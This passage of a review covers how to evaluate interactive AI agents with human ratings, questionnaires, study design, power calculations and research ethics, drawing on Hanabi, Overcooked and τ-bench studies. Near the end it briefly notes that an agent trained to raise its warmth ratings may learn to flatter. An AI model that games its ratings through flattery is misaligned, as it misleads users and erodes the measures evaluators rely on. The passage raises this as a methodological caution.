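The method also assumes that rated sessions are like unrated ones. Users chose whether to rate, and those who did had sent noticeably more messages. The other features differed little, which supports the assumption, but they don't capture every possible difference. If annoyed users tend to close the window without rating, the correction won't account for their annoyance, however many sessions the model processes. Comparing two agents removes this bias only if it affects both equally. Rated sessions with GPT-5 had about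 30% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, so users may have rated different kinds of session for the two agents.

### Users against benchmarks

Most developers use benchmarks to compare coding agents. In these benchmarks, the agent completes a fully specified task on its own and a program checks the result. Chen and colleagues matched seven benchmarks to the closest kinds of task in their data. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. The two measures differed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark and 18 points behind in user ratings.

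Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences was 0.66 for the two Claude models and −0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Seven data points are too few to show that these correlations differ from zero or from each other. Some kinds of task also had few ratings. With 35 ratings per agent, a rating difference would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the result for writing code from scratch probably isn't due to chance, but several smaller disagreements could be.

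These models are from 2025, so their rankings matter less now than the mismatch between benchmark results and users' judgments. Benchmarks don't measure whether an agent is pleasant to work with, and real users explain things badly, change their minds and give up. But the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is wrong, since users, like the customers in τ-bench, can be happy with a wrong result.

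### Keeping the probabilities

The better a team can predict human ratings, the fewer it needs to collect, and it may be able to improve its predictions using the model it already has. When a language model judges a session, developers often keep only its verdict, such as "satisfied", and discard its confidence.

Suppose a model calls every session satisfactory, with a probability of 95% for half of them and 55% for the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. The verdicts are all the same, so they don't correlate with the ratings and using them would save no ratings. Using the probabilities would save about 21% of the ratings, because they distinguish the sessions that are more likely to have gone badly.

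Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this with three language models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked each model for the probability of every category, then compared estimates based on all the probabilities with estimates based on only the most likely category. They wanted to estimate how categories varied between groups, for example whether hate speech was more common on one platform than another.

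Without human labels, the probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons. After a sample of human labels was used to correct the predictions, they were better in all nine and reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. The correction removes much of the harm from badly calibrated probabilities but keeps their information about which texts are doubtful.

Even with the probabilities, a poor model could give larger errors than human labels alone. This happened with two of the three models on the online comments, because Wang and Li used this form of correction without adjusting the weight. A second form, which learned from the human labels how to use the model's output, gave smaller errors than human labels alone in every case. With that form, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by up to about 12%, though for one model on the online comments the reduction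 was almost zero.

Nobody in this study interacted with an agent, and a five-minute episode is harder to judge than a sentence. But storing the model's probabilities takes almost no resources, and a team that stores only the verdicts must rerun the model to recover the probabilities.

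## What does psychology add to the evaluation of interactive agents?

Collecting ratings more cheaply only helps if the ratings measure something worth knowing. A program can check whether a cup is on the table, but nobody can directly observe whether an agent is helpful, trustworthy or a good partner. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. They call such qualities *constructs* and infer them from what people say and do.

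### From a word to a questionnaire

If a team asks only "Was the agent a good partner?", one participant may judge the agent by the score and another by how polite it was. Psychologists therefore first define the quality they want to measure (the construct) and then write several questions about it, so that an unusual reading of one question has little effect on the total.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for *perceived cooperativity*, which is how capable of cooperating a partner seems during a task and how well it seems to cooperate. They based its 15 statements on eight characteristics of good partners from earlier research, such as being predictable, accepting direction and showing what they are doing. People rate each statement, for example that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve",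 from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The researchers then had 94 students play Hanabi with another student, a rule-based program and a reinforcement learning agent. The students rated their confidence in each questionnaire answer. They were unusually unsure about one statement, and for two of the three partners their answers to it correlated at only about 0.3 with the rest of the questionnaire, so the researchers dropped it.

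Questionnaires often mix positive and negative statements about the same subject. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked players of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen, whether they had enjoyed playing with the agent and whether it had often got in their way. Anyone who ticks "strongly agree" for every statement contradicts themselves, which helps researchers spot careless answers.

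Some psychological constructs can be measured with only a few adjectives. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) measured two qualities that people quickly judge in a stranger. *Warmth* concerns whether someone's goals fit with yours, and *competence* concerns whether they can achieve their goals. Participants rated each agent on two adjectives for warmth (warm and well-intentioned) and two for competence (competent and intelligent).

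### Do the answers agree with each other?

*Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A common check on a questionnaire is *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when people's answers to the different questions go together. If the answers to every question vary equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of questions and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them.

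The 14 remaining questions about cooperativity had an average alpha of 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards. However, 14 questions can reach that alpha with an average correlation between questions of only about 0.5, while three questions would need about 0.8. Alpha also rises if researchers ask nearly the same question twice, although the second answer adds little information.

In Attig and colleagues' second questionnaire, about the feeling of being a team, the three questions about the participant's own contribution are weaker. Among the Hanabi players, these questions had an alpha of 0.37 to 0.50, so the average correlation between them was only about 0.2. *Factor analysis*, which sorts questions by how people's answers vary together, suggested that helping a partner and putting the shared goal first were separate things. Researchers who averaged the three answers would get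 a number with no clear meaning.

Alpha compares answers from one sitting. In McKee and colleagues' first experiment, each participant met each agent three times, so the researchers could also check whether people rated the same agent consistently from one meeting to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of the ratings was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent". Some of the variation may be real rather than measurement error, since no two games went the same way.

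### Do they measure the right thing?

*Validity* is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to measure, and no single number can establish it. Fourteen consistent answers could still measure how much people liked the agent rather than how well it cooperated.

McKee and colleagues had unusually direct evidence because they had built the differences into their agents. In their game, Coins, two players pick up coins in a small room. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two of the four agents had learned to value the other player's reward as well as their own. One agent of each kind had half of its actions replaced with random ones. Participants rated the agents that valued others' rewards as much warmer and those without random actions as more competent, so the adjectives reflected the intended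 differences.

Without such control over the agents, researchers check whether a questionnaire correlates with other measures as the theory predicts. Attig and colleagues expected cooperativity to correlate more strongly with competence than with warmth, and it did (0.74 versus 0.57 on average). They also expected the questionnaire to correlate more strongly with a system's perceived trustworthiness than with general acceptance of it, but found the reverse among 133 users of Tesla's trip planner (0.57 versus 0.64). This suggests that the questionnaire probably measures general approval in part.

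They also correctly predicted how people would rank the three Hanabi partners. The human partner scored an average of 4.1 out of 6, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. However, the researchers told participants whether each partner had been human before they filled in the questionnaire. This may explain the small gap between the human and the rule-based program, but it can't explain the large gap between the two programs, because participants knew that neither was human.

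### What people say and what they do

Participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, so McKee and colleagues also gave them a choice with money at stake. In their last experiment, 301 people played a game with an agent and rated the agent. They then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone.

Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. Perceived competence had no clear effect. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the ratings together reached 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the participant's game score. In two earlier experiments with 200 people in total, the ratings were also better than the game score at predicting which agents people said they preferred.

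This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the ratings. A participant who is annoyed with an agent may rate it as less warm and then decline to play with it, so both responses partly reflect the same annoyance. But the choice affected people's earnings, which makes it harder to dismiss the ratings as meaningless.

In the two earlier experiments, when people found agents equally warm, they also preferred the ones they considered less competent. This is probably because, in the game they played, a partner who is good at grabbing coins leaves fewer for them. Most people would not have the same preference for an agent that does a task for them, such as booking flights.

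With trust, what people say and what they do can differ even more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring trust, an attitude, separately from *reliance*, which is whether people act on the system's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust also followed the AI's advice more often and made less use of the evidence behind it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported little trust in AI but relied on it heavily, partly because asking it involved fewer social barriers than asking a human expert.

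An evaluation should count the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject, because more reliance isn't always better. Suppose an agent makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and two people rely on it equally, each accepting 80. One accepts exactly the right ones. The other chooses at random, so accepts about 16 wrong suggestions and rejects about 16 right ones. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that a three-question trust scale predicts whether people intend to rely on a system, but warns that a trust score alone can't establish good judgement.

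### Making the comparison fair

When every participant tries every agent, researchers can compare answers from the same person, so it matters less that some people rate generously or play well. But earlier games affect later ones. Participants learn, get bored, and may judge a mediocre agent kindly after a terrible one. Randomizing the order of the agents spreads these effects evenly across the agents but doesn't remove them. If each participant meets only one agent, nothing carries over, but the study needs more people.

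*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) combined the two designs by having each participant play Overcooked with three agents but in only one of three kitchens. The researchers also slowed the agents to the speed of an average player, so that participants wouldn't prefer an agent only for its fast reactions.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports another Hanabi study, with several other precautions. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. The system chose and ordered the agents at random. Participants knew them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot", so an agent's reputation couldn't influence the ratings. One of the eight agents, included as a control, chose its moves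 at random. It got the lowest ratings, as it should on any sensible measure of teamwork.

Training also involves chance, so two agents trained by the same method can behave differently. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained eight agents with each method and drew one at random for each participant. With only one agent per method, a lucky training run could make a method look better than it is.

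Researchers can also mislead themselves after the data arrive. If a team runs 20 independent tests on agents that don't differ at all, it has a 64% chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. *Preregistration* reduces this risk. The team publishes its main question, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before it collects any data, and any analysis it adds later counts as exploration. Teams can also use a stricter significance threshold, as Siu and colleagues did when they ran 18 tests and divided the usual 0.05 by 18.

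The analysis must also allow for several answers coming from the same person. A *mixed-effects model* does this by splitting each rating into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s rating of agent $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the agent, $u_i$ is the participant's general generosity, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, used a model of this kind for 2,083 ratings by 116 Overcooked players. Treating the ratings as coming from 2,083 different people would have made the results look far more certain than they were. A fuller model can also let the agent's effect vary between people, for instance if one agent suits beginners and another suits experts.

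### How many people does a study need?

The answer depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is called 80% *power*, with a test at the 5% level. The number of independent episodes it needs for each agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 353$$

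The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller differences take many more episodes to detect, and telling 65% from 70% takes about 1,370 per agent.

Episodes by the same person aren't independent, because someone who gives confusing instructions will probably do so every time. If each person plays $m$ episodes and the results of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of episodes rises by a factor of

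$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

If each person contributes ten episodes and the correlation between one person's episodes is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9, so the team needs about 671 episodes per agent. Each extra episode from the same person adds less information. Ten are equivalent to 5.3 independent episodes, and a hundred to only 9.2.

If every participant plays with both agents, the correlation becomes an advantage, because a confusing participant lowers both scores. The table's figures apply if such differences between people affect both agents equally and an episode lasts five minutes.

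| Design | People in total | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| One episode per person | 706 | 59 |
| Ten episodes per person, all with one agent | 136 | 113 |
| Ten episodes per person, five with each agent | 64 | 53 |

The last design needs less than half the time of the second, but it saves less time if people differ in which agent they work well with. For example, if the correlation is 0.1 between a person's episodes with the same agent but 0.05 between their episodes with different agents, the last design needs 82 people instead of 64.

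### When the higher score isn't the better partner

People's ratings of a teammate can be only weakly related to the score they achieve together. Siu and colleagues paid participants a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to prefer partners who helped them win. But when the researchers left out the random player, the game score had a correlation of only 0.20 with the teamwork rating, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. In the same group's earlier study, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), people generally viewed a learned agent negatively although its scores weren't significantly different from those of a rule-based one.

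Visible blunders seem to be part of the reason. Participants in the 2025 study could click a button whenever a move seemed questionable. Of the clicks that followed the agent playing a card, 43% concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding a card known to be playable 1% more often is associated with a 26% drop in the teamwork rating. The 26% figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random player made this mistake in more than 0.5% of its moves in games between agents.

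They also found that some measures that need no human participants, such as how varied an agent's moves are, predicted the ratings better than the human–agent score did. If this holds, a developer could use such a measure in training without collecting human data. But each agent has only one value for its variety of moves, so with the random player excluded, the finding is based on seven agents, however many people rated them.

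*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found a similar pattern in Overcooked. Eighty people played with several agents. The highest-scoring agent, E3T, had trained in the kitchens used for the test, but people gave significantly better ratings to an agent that had trained mainly in a huge variety of other kitchens. Agents trained that way adapted more to what people did and got out of their way, which may have lowered their scores when the person played badly. The paper cites an alpha of 0.87 to support its seven rating questions, but that shows only that the answers were consistent with one another. The data on how often players collided is better support because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

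In other studies, people's preferences matched the scores. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had 66 people rank three Overcooked partners, and 48 of them put the highest-scoring one first. That partner's average score was 28% higher than the next best. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, people preferred the higher-scoring agent in four of five kitchens, and in the fifth, that agent had no advantage in score. These results are consistent with people noticing large differences in score but choosing between agents with similar scores based on other qualities.

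One of those qualities is control. In McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, participants could sometimes tell their partner to favour or avoid certain jobs, such as delivering dishes. At the same score, they enjoyed working with this partner more than with one whose settings they couldn't see or change. The difference was about as large as the effect of delivering one more dish. They were also most likely to pick the controllable partner for the final round. Participants knew which partner they controlled, so their expectations may explain some of the effect.

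### Treating equal partners unequally

The studies so far mostly compare one agent with another. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) compares people's responses to agents with their responses to other people. It combines 146 studies, with 468 measured effects, in which the agent and the human partner performed equally well. The agents included robots, virtual characters and chatbots, and a hidden researcher controlled some of them.

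*Hedges' g* puts the studies on one scale. It is the difference between the average response to agents and the average response to people, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative values mean a lower response to agents.

| Response | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
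| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust, as reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, as shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
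| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

If responses follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means the average person dealing with an agent was less generous than about 74% of people dealing with a human. Yet people worked about as well with agents as with humans, and relied on them about as much.

The competence result matters most for evaluation because it shows that competence ratings don't simply measure performance. People rated agents as less competent than human partners who performed equally well. Ratings could still be used to compare two agents, since both would be underrated in the same way, but "rated as highly as a human" is a poor target. Appearance explains much of the gap, which was g = −0.61 when the agent looked different from the human partner but −0.17, and no longer significant, when they looked the same.

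Imagined encounters also gave misleading results. When studies asked people to picture an interaction, people rated agents much lower on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (−0.71), but the difference disappeared in live interactions (0.08). A team that asks people how they would feel about an agent described in writing may therefore learn little about the agent.

A non-significant average doesn't prove there is no difference. For trust shown in behaviour, the data are about 13 times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. For reported trust, they are only about three times more likely, so a modest difference remains possible. The studies also varied greatly. The most recent came out in 2024, so few can have involved agents like today's.

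### Inspecting systems and studying conversation

Some methods from human–computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, need very few participants. In a *heuristic evaluation*, a few specialists check a system against a list of design principles. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew up 14 such principles from 106 papers and tried them on nine agent systems. Two of them are that users should always be able to override an agent and that the agent and the user should share the work of recovering from mistakes.

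An inspection can reveal a missing "stop" button before anyone needs it, but it can't show how many users would have trouble. Researchers have to watch people use the system to find that out. They often ask participants to think aloud as they work, which can reveal why someone failed.

Zhu and colleagues also put consistency ahead of accuracy. If an agent always confuses the day and the month, its users learn to write out dates in full, whereas users of an agent that makes random mistakes half as often have to check everything. A benchmark that counts only errors would score the second agent higher.

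Research on conversation adds a way to measure mutual understanding. *Grounding* is how speakers make sure they have understood each other. If you ask an agent for the cup, it asks whether you mean the blue one, and you say yes, you are grounding the request together. According to the principle of *least collaborative effort*, people try to reduce the total effort of both speakers. A customer may type only "return my order" because the agent knows best which details it needs. An evaluation that penalises every extra turn will penalise a question that prevents a wrong return. A better evaluation would record how many turns it takes to clear up a misunderstanding and who puts in most of the effort.

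Zhou, Sun and colleagues drew on this research when they had 451 people take the customer's role in τ-bench. They asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, how much effort it took to answer its questions, how well the conversation flowed and whether they would use the agent again. On the question about success, participants could answer that company rules had prevented it and the agent had correctly said so. The benchmark's own pass-or-fail result was largely unrelated to these judgements of quality.

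### Do these methods fit machines, and are they worth the cost?

Many questionnaires were first designed to measure how people see each other. In research on human trust, *benevolence* (wishing someone well) and *integrity* (keeping to principles) are separate. When people rated an AI system in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the two had a correlation of 0.97, so the ratings barely distinguished them. Either people don't make this distinction for machines or the questions don't capture it.

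This is a good reason to retest a questionnaire with machines, but not to give up on questionnaires. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) developed a trust scale specifically for AI and found that it worked the same way across national groups and genders. Higher scores correlated with more frequent use of AI (0.44) and with signs of addiction to it (0.38), so a high score isn't a success in itself. Researchers can also leave out a construct that makes no sense for a system. Attig and colleagues, for example, didn't ask the Tesla drivers whether they felt like a team with their trip planner.

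The samples are often narrow. Of the 94 students in the Hanabi study, 74 were women, and their average age was 23. Of the 133 Tesla drivers, 127 were men. Random assignment makes a comparison between agents fair for the people in the study, but it can't show that others would rank the agents the same way. American dialect groups had different success rates with the same customer-service agent, which suggests that rankings might differ too. A team should recruit people like its future users and check whether the ranking changes between groups.

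Novelty is harder to deal with, because people may tire of an agent they liked at first or learn to work with one that frustrated them. McKee and colleagues' choice experiment took about six minutes per person. The Hanabi players answered Attig and colleagues' teamwork questionnaire after two games, although it is meant for partnerships that develop over time. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which the preferences people stated at the start often differed from what they later did, and changed over time. The only real remedy is to bring people back after days or weeks. The team then has to record who doesn't return, because the people who disliked the agent may be the first to drop out.

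All of this adds to the cost of already scarce data, but a careful study can still be fairly cheap. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compared six methods with 73 people at $11 each, or $803 before fees. Randomizing the order and hiding names costs almost nothing. An unreliable questionnaire makes a study more expensive, because the number of people needed to detect a given difference is inversely proportional to the reliability of the measure. A scale with a reliability of 0.4 needs 2.25 times as many participants as one with a reliability of 0.9.

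An agent trained to raise its ratings for warmth may learn to flatter. McKee and colleagues suggest that preferences could be a useful training target but warn that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A team that trains on a questionnaire therefore needs a different measure for the final evaluation, such as whether people come back to the agent.

### What researchers owe participants and readers

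An ethics committee reviews the risks of a study, what participants are told before they consent, how much they are paid and what happens to their data. The risks of playing a card game with an agent are small, and the committee at MIT classed Siu and colleagues' experiment as minimal-risk. Attig and colleagues needed approval for their Hanabi study from both a university and Honda, whose research institute employs some of them.

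Some features of good design create ethical problems. Hiding a partner's identity withholds information from participants, so researchers should tell them beforehand that the partner may be a program, and afterwards whether it was. Paying by score encourages effort, but in Siu and colleagues' experiment it also made people who happened to get the random player likely to earn less. A base payment, such as the $5 in that experiment, limits the unfairness. Even a game about coins can upset people. One of McKee and colleagues' participants wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards an agent, while others felt guilty about taking coins from a generous one. Participants should be able to stop without losing the pay they have earned.

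Protecting privacy can also conflict with describing the sample. Siu and colleagues avoided collecting anything that could identify participants, including their ages, so they can't tell whether older and younger people reacted differently. Recording broad age bands would have been a reasonable compromise.

A report should give the exact questions, their reliability in this sample, the order of conditions and what participants knew about their partners. It should also say which version of each agent participants met, how many people the researchers excluded and why, and the size of the differences, with intervals. Siu and colleagues, for example, report that 245 people finished but a server fault lost the scores of four. Leaving out such details wastes participants' time, because other researchers can't use the results. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues had to exclude 25 articles from their main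 analysis because the statistics were missing or unsuitable, and could recover approximate results from only 16 of them.
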